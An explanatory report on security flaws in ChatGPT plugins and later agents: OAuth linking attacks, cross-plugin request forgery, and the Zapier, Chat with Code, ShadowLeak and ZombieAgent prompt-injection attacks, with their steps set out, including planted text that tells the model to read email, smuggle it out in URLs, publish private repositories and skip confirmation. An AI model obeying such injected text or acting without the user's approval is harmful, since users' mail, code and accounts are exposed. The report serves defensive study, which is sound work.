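# OAuth, account-linking and cross-plugin request forgery flaws in ChatGPT plugins and GPT actions

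## How ChatGPT plugins worked and how they were linked to user accounts

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from March 2023 to April 2024, were third-party web services that ChatGPT could call during a conversation. A plugin might look up flights, read a web page, search the user's mail or open their private code. For mail and code, it needed access to the user's account on another service. Users granted that access through OAuth, a standard that lets people authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing their password.

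In 2023 security researchers found two ways to attack users through plugins. Text planted on a web page could make ChatGPT call a different plugin that had access to the user's mail or code. Mistakes in the OAuth login also let an attacker install a plugin on someone else's ChatGPT account, or get into an account that a victim had linked. Testers often check a chat system by sending prompts to one address and judging the replies. Whether such a test could have found these flaws depends on where each one was: in the model's handling of text, at ChatGPT's own web addresses, or on a plugin developer's server.

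### From launch to closure

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023 and began admitting users and developers from a waitlist that day, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Twelve companies had built the first third-party plugins, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier (a service that connects other applications, including email), according to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*. OpenAI ran two more itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. On 12 May 2023 it started opening plugins to everyone on ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan. By then there were more than 70 third-party plugins, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is rolling out ChatGPT Plugins to Plus subscribers*. The store stopped accepting new plugins in November 2023, and Yan, Wan and colleagues then counted 1,038 (*Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, 2024).

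On 6 November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. A GPT can have an action, which is an outside web service attached to it, and GPT actions replaced plugins. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install a plugin or start a new chat with one, and existing plugin chats ended on 9 April 2024. Both dates come from a post on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, and Zapier gave its customers the same dates.

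OpenAI has since reused the name "plugin" for a different product. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a ChatGPT plugin in 2026 as a bundle of written instructions and connected apps. It connects to outside services through MCP servers, which offer tools to AI applications using the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced in November 2024.

### The parts of a plugin

A plugin's functions ran on the developer's own server, which had an API, a set of web addresses that other programs can call. The developer listed each address and the parameters it accepted in a file written in the standard OpenAPI format. A second, shorter file, the manifest, gave ChatGPT a description of the plugin and the location of the OpenAPI file. Yan and colleagues report that the manifest had to be on the API's own domain, at the path `/.well-known/ai-plugin.json`.

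OpenAI published a sample manifest for a plugin that manages to-do lists. It has one name and description for people, another name and description for the model, and a field for the login method, which the sample sets to "none". The description for the model mattered most in operation because ChatGPT put the documentation of every enabled plugin in the text the model received at the start of a chat, so a plugin's developer wrote part of the model's instructions.

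Outsiders could not see how the model worked internally, so Yan and colleagues worked out the rest by building a plugin, logging each request that reached its server and capturing the network traffic. Their example is a question about the weather in New York on 7 June. ChatGPT compared the question with the descriptions of the installed plugins and picked Weather Manager. It then put the place and date from the question into a request that fitted the plugin's API. The plugin's server returned the temperature, wind, humidity and chance of rain in JSON, a structured text format, and the model turned this into a sentence or two for the user.

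ChatGPT called Weather Manager without being told to. A user could enable up to three plugins in a chat, according to a guide from MIT Sloan, and the model then chose which of them to use, if any. The server's response went into the conversation as text for the model to read. This was fairly harmless for a weather service, but a plugin that fetched web pages brought in text written by whoever had created the page.

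### Linking an account, in two hops

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines OAuth as a way for a third-party application to get limited access to a web service on a user's behalf, after the user approves. It calls the application requesting access the client and the system granting it the authorization server. Plugins often involved two grants, one inside the other.

Take an invented user, Ines, and an invented plugin, Branchline, which answers questions about code that its users keep on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

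1. Ines clicks "Install". ChatGPT sends her browser to Branchline's login page. The link carries an identifier for ChatGPT, a `redirect_uri` that names ChatGPT's callback (the address to which the browser should return), and a `state` value.
2. Branchline opens an account for Ines. It cannot read her code yet, so it sends her browser on to GitHub with a link of its own, which names Branchline's callback and carries a second `state` value.
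3. Ines approves the request at GitHub. GitHub sends the browser back to Branchline's callback with an authorization code, a short-lived secret.
4. Branchline's server passes the code directly to GitHub's server and receives an access token, the credential that opens Ines's code. Branchline stores it under her new account.
5. Branchline now generates an authorization code of its own and sends the browser back to ChatGPT's callback with it.
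6. ChatGPT's server exchanges that code at Branchline for another access token, which opens Ines's Branchline account. The plugin is ready.

ChatGPT is the OAuth client of Branchline, and Branchline is the OAuth client of GitHub. According to *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024), the real plugin AskTheCode followed this pattern. It created an account for each user, obtained and stored their GitHub credentials, and then generated a code for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's callback had the form `/aip/{plugin_ID}/oauth/callback`, with the code added at the end.

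ChatGPT never holds Ines's GitHub token. When she asks for a list of her private projects, ChatGPT sends Branchline a request with its Branchline token, and Branchline fetches the list with the GitHub token it has stored. An attacker who gets into her Branchline account can therefore read her code without going through GitHub's login page, even if GitHub handled steps 3 and 4 correctly. Her code is only as secure as the weaker of the two connections, and the security of the one between ChatGPT and Branchline depends on the login that the plugin's developer built.

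### What each check protects

The authorization code keeps the access token out of the browser. Web addresses can leak because they stay in the browser's history and a page can send its own address to other sites whose content it loads. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises against an older form of OAuth that put the token in the address. A leaked code does less damage because the authorization server must refuse it after its first use. A client that runs on a server can also have its own secret, without which a thief cannot directly exchange the code for a token.

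An attacker can get around ChatGPT's secret through what Lodderstedt and colleagues call authorization code injection. Suppose the attacker has an unused code that Branchline issued for Ines. The attacker starts installing Branchline on their own ChatGPT account, waits for Branchline to return a code, and replaces it with the stolen one. They don't need to control the network, because Branchline's reply passes through their own browser. ChatGPT then presents the stolen code with its own secret, and Branchline accepts it. The attacker's ChatGPT account now has access to Ines's Branchline account. Carmel compares the code to a password, which is roughly accurate until the code is used. If Branchline issues codes without checking who is asking, the attacker doesn't even need to steal one, and no OAuth parameter protects against this.

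The **redirect_uri** parameter sets where the code is sent, and the authorization server has to check it. If Branchline accepts any address, an attacker can copy a genuine installation link, replace ChatGPT's callback with the address of their own site and send the link to Ines. She sees Branchline's real login page. If Branchline approves returning users automatically, she may see nothing before her code reaches the attacker's site.

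Partial checks fail too. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a server accepts any address that fits a wildcard pattern meant to cover the subdomains of one site. A careless implementation also accepts an attacker's domain with the expected name added after the slash. They call for exact, character-by-character comparison, with a narrow exception for applications that run on the user's own machine. The 2012 standard also has the server compare the `redirect_uri` again when the client exchanges the code, which would stop a code obtained through a doctored link from being accepted. Lodderstedt and colleagues observe that providers very often skip this comparison, perhaps because the specification gives little hint that security depends on it.

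The **state** parameter lets ChatGPT check that the browser arriving at its callback is the one that began the flow. ChatGPT should put an unguessable value in the first link, remember it for Ines's browser session, and reject any callback that doesn't include it. Without this check, an attacker can start installing Branchline with their own account, stop before the last redirect, and send Ines the callback link containing their authorization code. If she clicks it, her ChatGPT is connected to the attacker's Branchline account.

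The attacker has given Ines's ChatGPT access to the attacker's own account, so whatever it sends to the plugin from then on lands in an account that the attacker can open. If the attacker also wrote the plugin, the data goes straight to the attacker's server. The `state` value has to be random and usable only once, because one that an attacker can predict gives no more protection than a missing one.

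**PKCE.** The name stands for Proof Key for Code Exchange, and Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, designed it for phone apps, where a malicious app could intercept the code on its way back. For each flow the client makes up a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it to itself. The first link carries only a fingerprint of the verifier, the code challenge:

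`code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))`

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so reading the challenge does not reveal the verifier. The authorization server stores the challenge with the code it issues. When the client exchanges the code, it must present the verifier. The server hashes the verifier and refuses the code if the result does not match the stored challenge, so a stolen code is useless without the verifier. Injecting Ines's code into the attacker's session also fails, because ChatGPT would present the verifier from that session, which does not match the challenge stored with her code. PKCE can also do the job of `state`, because a code from the attacker's flow does not match the verifier from Ines's.

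PKCE does not make up for a missing `redirect_uri` check, however. An attacker who writes the link that Ines opens can include the challenge from their own session, so the code that comes back will match that session. Lodderstedt and colleagues call this attack complex because the attacker has to coordinate two sessions, but they still ask for the other protections alongside PKCE.

A platform with hundreds of plugins must track which plugin a returning authorization code belongs to. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), a draft standard, describes an attack that is possible when the platform gets this wrong. Suppose Ines starts to link a malicious tool. The tool's server redirects her browser to the login page of an honest tool that she already uses, keeping the `state` value from the flow she began. The honest tool issues a code,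 and the platform assumes that it came from the malicious tool and sends it to the attacker's server for exchange. To prevent this, the platform can give each tool a separate callback and check that the callback receiving the code matches the tool the user chose at the start. ChatGPT's callback contained the plugin's identifier, which met the first of these two requirements.

The same draft describes an attack that PKCE cannot stop. An attacker starts linking a tool to their own account on the platform, then sends the unfinished login link to the victim, who completes it. If the platform uses the link to decide which account to connect, without checking whose browser has returned, it links the victim's tool account to the attacker's platform account. The PKCE verifier still matches because no code was stolen or swapped.

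Nearly all of this was available to developers in 2023, though the exact-match rule took its present form only in January 2025, after plugins had closed. The guidance still recommends PKCE, rather than requiring it, for clients that can keep a secret. A 2023 plugin installation link reproduced by Carmel has a `redirect_uri` and a `state` but no PKCE code challenge, so that plugin had to rely on the `redirect_uri` and `state` checks alone.

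### Forged requests and planted instructions

The `state` parameter prevents a form of cross-site request forgery. In a typical attack, a malicious page or link makes the victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the victim's cookies, so the site treats the request as the victim's own. In the OAuth version, the forged request goes to the callback.

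Security engineers call a program in the browser's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority tricks it into acting on their behalf. Permission checks do little to help, because the deputy does have permission but is using it for the wrong person.

Once Ines has linked Branchline, ChatGPT too can become a confused deputy through indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. This works because the model receives the user's request, the plugins' documentation and the fetched content as a single text, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and material to read. OpenAI knew of the general danger before launch. It wrote in the launch post that testers it had asked to attack the system found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection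 and send fraudulent email.

Suppose Ines has Branchline and a web-reading plugin enabled in the same chat and asks for a summary of a page. The page contains a line telling the assistant to open her private projects. If the model follows that instruction, ChatGPT sends Branchline a request that has a valid token and looks like any other. This is cross-plugin request forgery, in which content fetched by one plugin makes ChatGPT call another with the user's authority. Flawless account linking would not prevent it, because every OAuth check had already passed when Ines installed the plugin. The main restriction on OpenAI's own browsing plugin, which could retrieve pages but not submit forms, would not prevent it either, because it did not limit other plugins. Prevention requires a check between the model's decision and the call, such as asking the user to confirm, which GPT actions later introduced.

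An attacker can plant such a line on a page, but a tester could also type it into the chat. The codes and `state` values used in account linking, by contrast, pass between the browser and the servers and never appear in a prompt or a reply. A chat endpoint is the single address where a program sends a prompt and receives the model's answer. An endpoint scanner is a tool that sends many test prompts to a chat endpoint and judges the answers.

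## The web page that made ChatGPT read a user's email through Zapier, May 2023

On 19 May 2023, a week after OpenAI began opening plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, the security researcher Johann Rehberger posted a screenshot of a cross-plugin request forgery attack. A web page had made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through the Zapier plugin and send a summary to an outside server. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that it was the first working attack he had seen that extracted private data through ChatGPT plugins.

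### The flight search that came first

Rehberger had already seen one plugin trigger another in a harmless case. ChatGPT opened a web page containing an instruction to look for flights, then ran the search through the Expedia plugin without any further action from the user. In an earlier post, *ChatGPT Plugins: Data Exfiltration via Images & Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, he described this as a variant of cross-site request forgery that needed its own name.

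The flight search wasted only a little time and computation, but with a grocery-buying plugin, the page could have caused ChatGPT to place an order.

The same post described a way to get data out of a chat. ChatGPT automatically displayed any image whose address appeared in its reply. Planted text could make the model summarize the conversation and add the summary to the address of an image on an attacker's server. The server received the summary as soon as ChatGPT tried to show the image. Roman Samoilenko had found this flaw in late March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. OpenAI replied that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no change.

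So a web page could trigger a plugin, and an attacker could use a URL to send data out. For a serious attack, Rehberger needed a plugin with access to private data.

### From the page to the inbox

Zapier's plugin could reach email, Google Drive, Slack and thousands of other services. Mike Knoop explained how it worked in an interview with Asplund, *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*. The user approved the connection in an OAuth-style window and chose which actions ChatGPT could use. ChatGPT sent Zapier an instruction in plain language, such as a request for the latest email from a certain person. Zapier's own language model turned this into a request to Gmail, and Zapier signed it with the credentials it held for the user. Zapier then cut the result to at most 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and returned it to ChatGPT.

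The attack therefore needed a user who had allowed ChatGPT to search their Gmail and had a plugin that could open web pages. Rehberger used WebPilot to open the pages. He described the sequence in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

1. The attacker puts instructions for the model on a web page. No plugin is involved yet, and the user sees nothing. The attacker doesn't have to own the page, because anyone who can add text to it can do the same.
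2. The user asks ChatGPT to visit the page, and ChatGPT calls WebPilot to fetch it. The page is public, so WebPilot needs no access to the user's accounts. The user sees ChatGPT doing what they asked.
3. WebPilot returns the text of the page, and the model begins to follow the instructions in it. No plugin acts at this point. The user sees a line announcing that the injection has worked and that ChatGPT is reading their email, which Rehberger included only for the demonstration.
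4. ChatGPT calls Zapier, which reads the latest email with the permissions that the user gave when setting up the plugin. Nobody asks the user to approve this particular request. The model then summarizes the email in 20 words and encodes the summary so that it can form part of a web address.
5. The model adds the encoded summary to an address on the attacker's server. This involves no plugin and no permission.
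6. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to load that address. The request looks like an ordinary page visit and needs no account. The attacker's server receives the summary, and again ChatGPT has not asked the user anything.

The user could see some of this on the screen. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* quotes the output from Rehberger's screenshot, in which ChatGPT listed the next steps in its instructions as finding the latest email, summarizing it, adding the summary to a URL and loading that URL. It then continued without waiting for an answer.

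The retrieve-only limit on OpenAI's own browsing plugin would not have kept the email in, since step 6 does nothing except retrieve a page.

Rehberger withheld the injected text at first and later published it with his explanation. It was a few sentences of ordinary English inside a normal HTML page. The opening was meant to catch the model's attention. The next part repeatedly told the model to print nothing, so that the page's real content would stay out of the reply. A third part produced the message announcing success. The text then listed the operations to perform on the email, in order, and included the attacker's address.

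The last part told the model that it did not have to ask for permission. Rehberger added it because ChatGPT sometimes checked with the user before going on. Checking was a tendency of the model that no separate program enforced, so a sentence on a web page could override it.

### What the demonstration did and did not include

In the demonstration, ChatGPT read only the most recent email, summarized it in about 20 words and sent the summary out in a web address.

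ChatGPT sent no email in Rehberger's demonstration, or in the descriptions that Willison and others gave at the time, though some accounts say it did. The confusion may come partly from Rehberger's later summary in *Trust No AI* (2024), which correctly describes the attack as stealing a user's email but describes the remedy as a confirmation "before sending an email". OpenAI's launch post had also mentioned fraudulent email, but without a worked example.

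Sending email was probably possible too. Knoop said that Zapier offered actions for sending email and for saving a draft, and a user who had enabled the sending action would have given ChatGPT the permission it needed. This is an inference from how the plugin worked, and nobody appears to have published a demonstration with these two plugins.

Thacker, a security researcher who wrote about the attack on the day of Rehberger's announcement, described a second hypothetical extension of it. Email often contains password-reset links, and an attacker who could read the inbox might use them to take over the victim's other accounts. Thacker included sample instructions for this scenario, but noted that they did not work and were only meant to illustrate the idea.

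### How it differs from cross-site request forgery

In this kind of forgery, ChatGPT takes the role of the browser. It attaches the OAuth token it received when the user installed the plugin, just as a browser would attach cookies.

MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, lists three conditions that make a website vulnerable: the site uses requests to change something on its server, it relies only on cookies to recognize the user, and an attacker can predict every parameter the request must contain. Two of these conditions matter much less when the deputy is a language model.

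Cross-site request forgery usually targets requests with lasting effects, such as a bank transfer or a new email address on an account. As OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* explains, an attacker gains nothing by forcing a browser to retrieve the victim's data, because the response goes to the victim. In Rehberger's attack, Zapier's response also went to the victim's chat. But the attacker's instructions were in that chat too, and the model followed them, passing the contents of the email from one plugin to the next. This made even a plugin that could only read data worth attacking. Plugins that could write were also exposed, as Rehberger showed soon afterwards with one that could change settings on GitHub.

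An attacker forging a browser request also needs predictable parameters, because they have to work out exactly what the site expects. ChatGPT had each plugin's documentation and could fill in the parameters itself, and Zapier required only an instruction in plain language. This weakens a standard defence, in which the site puts a random value in each form and rejects any request without it. A malicious page cannot guess the value, but if a plugin gave it to ChatGPT, the model could include it in a forged call as it would in a real one.

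Planted text is less reliable for the attacker than a forged link, which a browser loads every time, because a model may not follow the text or may stop to check with the user.

### Zapier's confirmation page

Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm each action on its own website. In *Zapier's AI Features*, Goss gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT to draft an email. ChatGPT replied with a link for reviewing the draft, which opened another browser window where the user could click "Edit" to change the action or "Run" to carry it out.

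The check had to cover reading as well as writing, because the attack only read data. Zapier's later help page, *Use AI actions within an AI app*, says that the user must confirm an action before the AI app can use its results. This rule would stop the attack at step 4. The user, who asked about a web page, would see a Zapier prompt to confirm a search of their mail, and the model would have no email to summarize until they clicked "Run".

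Rehberger stressed that the confirmation must be authenticated, meaning that Zapier must check that the person confirming is the logged-in user. If opening the link were enough, the injected text could tell ChatGPT to open it, and WebPilot would approve the request for the attacker. Asking the user to confirm in the chat has a similar weakness, because the model interpreting the answer is already following the attacker's text. The user's Zapier login is in their own browser, where neither the model nor WebPilot can use it.

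Developers and users disliked the extra step. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?* on OpenAI's forum, Saif wrote that approving every request on Zapier's site made the experience worse, and asked whether there was a middle ground for a plugin that handled email. Nobody offered one, and one reply said that if an easy, known solution existed, it would already be in place. In *ChatGPT without Review & Confirm Action* on Zapier's forum, a user updating customer records through the plugin complained that the prompt interrupted the work every time.

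The objection also concerns security, since people who must approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. Zapier eventually made the check optional in many cases. According to Zapier's *Create AI actions within an AI app*, users could turn off the preview for an action unless the app's developer had made it compulsory, and actions inside GPTs showed no preview by default. The protection that Zapier added after the 2023 attack was therefore off by default in GPTs, which replaced plugins, unless the user or OpenAI added a check. ChatGPT seems to have had its own check by October 2025, because Wojciech (2025), in *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT*, had turned off Zapier's preview and found that ChatGPT still asked for confirmation of every action.

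### Rehberger's proposals for the platform

Zapier could protect only its own plugin, and Rehberger wanted OpenAI to deal with the problem for all plugins. He proposed that by default one plugin should not be able to invoke another, especially one that could do serious damage, such as a plugin that handled personal information or acted as the user. He also proposed that ChatGPT show users which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send, and perhaps let them edit the data first.

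He also asked for written guidance on which attacks ChatGPT would stop and which ones developers had to stop themselves, since developers had little to go on. His own rule was that ChatGPT should not trust what plugins return, and plugins should not assume that a call from ChatGPT reflects what the user wants.

His most far-reaching suggestion was isolation, based on a two-model design by Willison. One model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while the other can call tools but never receives that text directly. In the email attack, the first model would have read the planted instructions but been unable to call Zapier. This design makes some useful requests harder, because users often want ChatGPT to read something and then act on it.

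OpenAI acknowledged the general problem on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates*. It cited a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted output from a tool made the model take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. All three examples are write actions, so a developer who required confirmation only for those would still have let the model read email without asking.

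OpenAI also added a criterion on user confirmation for plugins in its store. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* discusses this criterion alongside the attack on GitHub code.

Web pages could still make ChatGPT call tools in 2024, after OpenAI had closed the plugin store. Rehberger found that his older browsing demonstrations no longer worked, but that small changes in wording revived them. In Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, text on a web page made ChatGPT generate an image from the user's stored memories, add new memories and delete old ones. He wrote that OpenAI had introduced a confirmation setting for GPT actions, but that most of his suggestions from the year before still applied. He now also recommended that ChatGPT track whether a chat contained untrusted text, and stop calling sensitive tools automatically once it did.

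### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

By 2025 users could connect Gmail, GitHub and other accounts to ChatGPT through a feature called Connectors, which OpenAI later renamed "apps". ChatGPT could now read mail and open web pages itself, so users no longer needed two plugins from different developers. The security company Radware found that an attacker could still combine these two abilities.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. The attacker emailed the victim what looked like a note about a company restructuring, with instructions to the model that could be hidden in tiny or white text. When the victim later asked Deep Research to go through the day's email, it read the attacker's message and a genuine one from the personnel department. It then took an employee's name and address from the genuine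 message and sent them to the attacker's server in a URL.

In 2023 the victim had to open a page that the attacker had prepared. Later, the attacker needed only the victim's email address, because they could email the instructions to the same mailbox that held the data.

The model was harder to fool than in 2023. Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, even when the researchers presented it as the user's own request. They asked the agent about its tools and learned that one of them could open an address directly. They then told it to use that tool and to retry after failures, which sometimes worked, but the agent often left out the personal data. Finally, they told it to convert the data to Base64, a simple encoding that anyone can reverse, and described this as a security measure. The model encoded the data before it called the tool, so any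 later check received only what looked like a meaningless string. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

Radware emphasizes that the data left from OpenAI's servers, where a company's own security systems could not see it. This differed from image-based attacks, which leaked data through the user's browser, but less from the Zapier attack, in which WebPilot also made the final request from outside the user's computer.

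Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Under OpenAI's new restriction, ChatGPT could open a web address exactly as it found it but could no longer add anything to it, which ruled out step 5 of the 2023 attack.

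Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, got around this without altering any address. The attacker's email contained a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The instructions told ChatGPT to spell out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses one after another. To keep the characters in order, the attacker supplied a separate set of addresses for each position, so a block of ten characters needed 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. The attacker learned the data from which addresses ChatGPT opened, although none of them contained private data.

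ZombieAgent also made the attack persistent. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory feature in a chat after it had used a connected account, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected account afterwards. If the victim uploaded a file prepared by the attacker, instructions in it could add a rule to ChatGPT's memory. The rule made ChatGPT look up a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions each time the victim wrote a message, before doing anything else. Another version collected addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attack could spread. The addresses went to the attacker's server, which emailed the new victims, so ChatGPT sent no email itself.

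Radware reported these flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. According to the news article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this kind of check. A separate crawler records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the crawler's index, it is unlikely to contain a particular user's data, so ChatGPT may load it automatically. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

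This check blocks the ShadowLeak address, which did not exist until the model put the victim's data in it. Its protection against ZombieAgent is less certain in principle, because those addresses were the same for every victim. An attacker who got a page for each letter into the index beforehand might still spell out data, unless another safeguard intervened. OpenAI describes the check as one of several layers of protection and says it does not make a page's content trustworthy. The check also covers only data that leaves in a web address, so it would not stop planted text from making ChatGPT change or delete something in a linked account.

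## The Chat with Code plugin and OpenAI's rule on user confirmation, 2023

After the Zapier attack, Rehberger looked for other plugins with the same weakness and found Chat with Code, which could work inside a user's GitHub account. If a user had the plugin enabled, a web page could make ChatGPT publish their private code. OpenAI had by then told developers that plugins must ask for confirmation before acting, but Chat with Code was available in OpenAI's store even though it didn't do this.

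### Choosing plugins to test

Rehberger collected the metadata of all 445 plugins then approved in the store and found that 51, about 11 percent, used OAuth. According to Embrace The Red, he reasoned that a plugin with an OAuth login probably acts on the user's behalf and may have access to personal data or to the user's servers.

This search took little effort because each plugin's manifest lists its login method, so he could check the whole store without installing anything. But the manifest entry shows only that a plugin has a login. A plugin might use OAuth just to recognize returning customers, and an attacker would gain little by triggering it. Even Chat with Code could run without a GitHub login, according to the developer's notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *github-chatgpt-plugin*. Users who skipped the login could still ask about public code, but the plugin could not access their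 private code.

The filter also misses plugins that get access to users' systems without OAuth. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024) examined 268 plugins that were in the store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They read each plugin's manifest and API description, then installed the ones that looked risky. Two of these managed users' servers over SSH, a standard for remote login. ChatSSHPlug asked users for their password or private key, and AutoInfra had them add its own key to the list their server accepted. Either arrangement could give the plugin's developer control of the server.

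OpenAI's store criteria required any plugin that takes actions in the world to use OAuth, according to a forum user who replied to Dariel in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*. The rule would have closed this gap if every developer had followed it.

Rehberger tested only a few of the 51 plugins, over several weeks. He found others that were vulnerable to cross-plugin request forgery, and says an attacker could use them to read personal information, steal secrets or run code on remote machines. He doesn't say how many he tested or how many passed, so his results can't be used to estimate how common the flaw was. He also couldn't determine from the metadata whether a plugin's login was secure, because that requires going through the login and checking the `redirect_uri` and `state` values.

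### From a web page to public code

A plugin's developer normally listed a separate address for each function. Chat with Code had one general address, `/api/repo`, and let ChatGPT choose the function and its inputs. In the developer's example, a user asked for a description of a repository (a project's folder of code on GitHub). ChatGPT chose the function `repos.get` from Octokit, a software library for GitHub's API, and filled in the names of the owner and the repository. The plugin ran that function and returned GitHub's raw response.

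The plugin's description for the model gave a few example commands, such as listing repositories and creating an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks). It did not mention making repositories public, but ChatGPT could still do that because it could choose any library function that the user's GitHub login permitted.

The attack began like the one on Zapier, with a user asking ChatGPT to visit a page that contained planted instructions. Rehberger published the instructions in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, after OpenAI had removed the plugin. The six short lines of English named the model Mallory, a traditional name for an attacker in cryptography, and told it to keep its replies to a few words. They then told it to call Chat with Code as the logged-in user, make every private repository public, and thank the user with a list of the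 changes. The last line told it not to ask for confirmation.

ChatGPT did this, presumably through a series of calls, one to list the repositories and then one for each repository it changed. The user approved none of these calls.

In the email attack, ChatGPT had to send the stolen data out in a web address. The attacker didn't need that step here, because anyone can copy a public repository from GitHub. Making a repository private again doesn't delete copies that other people have already made.

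Rehberger also put a milder version online that readers could try at their own risk with WebPilot and Chat with Code. It created a repository called GOT-PWNED (slang for "got hacked") and opened an issue in each of the user's private repositories, with a question about why this was possible as the title. The demonstration exposed no code and was easy to clean up after, but it showed that a web page could write to private repositories.

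The new repository and the issues were on GitHub, where the user could find them after closing the chat. The chat was a poor record of the attack because ChatGPT listed the repositories it had published only because the planted text included an instruction to do so. The text used against Zapier had included an instruction to print nothing. A model can also output a success message when a call has failed. To confirm the attack, a tester needed a GitHub account with private repositories and a working login to the plugin, and had to check GitHub afterwards.

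Rehberger was still exploring whether the attack could work with Chat with Code alone. The plugin returned raw text from GitHub, so an attacker could plant instructions in a public repository and wait for a user to ask about it. The same plugin would then deliver the instructions and carry them out. His earlier proposal to block plugins from calling one another by default would not stop this version of the attack.

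### The rule and the store's review

In its published criteria, OpenAI said it would reject plugins that took actions without first making users confirm them. The list in the reply to Dariel names Zapier as the example to follow. Rehberger wrote that he felt slightly responsible for the rule.

The developer documentation had a narrower rule, which required developers to build a confirmation step for POST requests, according to a passage quoted in *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Programs normally use GET requests to retrieve something and POST requests to submit or change something, but developers don't always follow this convention. In *Plugins not following openapi.yaml specs for GET and POST endpoints?*, a developer found that ChatGPT kept sending GET requests to addresses that accepted only POST. The developer worked around this by accepting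 GET requests for those actions as well, which the documentation's wording didn't cover.

Chat with Code met neither version of the rule, and Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing its review. OpenAI may have approved the plugin before it wrote the rule, in which case it failed to recheck older plugins. Iqbal and colleagues also doubted that OpenAI fully enforced its restrictions, but their finding is not fully independent because they relied partly on Rehberger's post. They also say that one person reviewed all published plugins, citing a social media post by OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick about having to test hundreds of plugins personally. The post suggests that the review team was very small but does not prove that it was one person.

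The ChatGPT plugin store had 814 plugins by late July 2023, 61 of them new that week, according to What's brewing in AI's *New plugins, security concerns of ChatGPT Plugins, reporting feature on whatplugin.ai*.

OpenAI did reject some plugins during review. It rejected Dariel's because it generated video. It also rejected a security-testing plugin by Cos, who said in *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note* that the plugin took no action without the user's permission. These cases are too few to show how reviewers worked. But a reviewer can spot an unwelcome subject from a plugin's description, whereas finding a missing confirmation step requires logging in to a real account and trying to change something.

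Even a careful review covered a plugin only as it was at the time. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in *What to do if your plugin is rejected, find help*, ChatGPT fetched the plugin's API description again with each request, so changes reached users immediately. Developers had to resubmit a plugin only if they changed its manifest. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but the code ran on the developer's server, where OpenAI could not see it.

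### The accidental issue and the plugin's removal

Chat with Code stayed in the store after Rehberger published his demonstration. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue without being asked. The user had enabled Chat with Code and another plugin, Link Reader, and nobody seems to have planted any instructions. Creating an issue was one of the example commands in the plugin's description, so the model may simply have chosen it as a sensible next step. ChatGPT told the user it would ask permission in future, but that promise could apply only to the same chat.

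The report reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A few hours later OpenAI removed the plugin, on the grounds that it did not require user confirmation. A comment in the discussion linked to Rehberger's demonstration, so OpenAI may have been reacting to that as well as to the report. OpenAI enforced the rule after the problem drew public attention, although anyone could have tested whether the plugin complied by asking ChatGPT to create an issue.

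According to the developer's notes, OpenAI found the plugin "too autonomous", and an update would require explicit confirmation before the plugin posted or deleted anything. The notes still listed the update as pending when the developer last changed the project, in September 2023. Embrace The Red warned that other plugins remained vulnerable.

### Rehberger's reports and OpenAI's position

Rehberger says he contacted OpenAI about these problems at least four times over a few months and got little or no response. He also wrote to plugin developers, but some never answered, and some contact addresses in the metadata led to missing pages. With so many new plugins arriving, he gave up on this approach and published.

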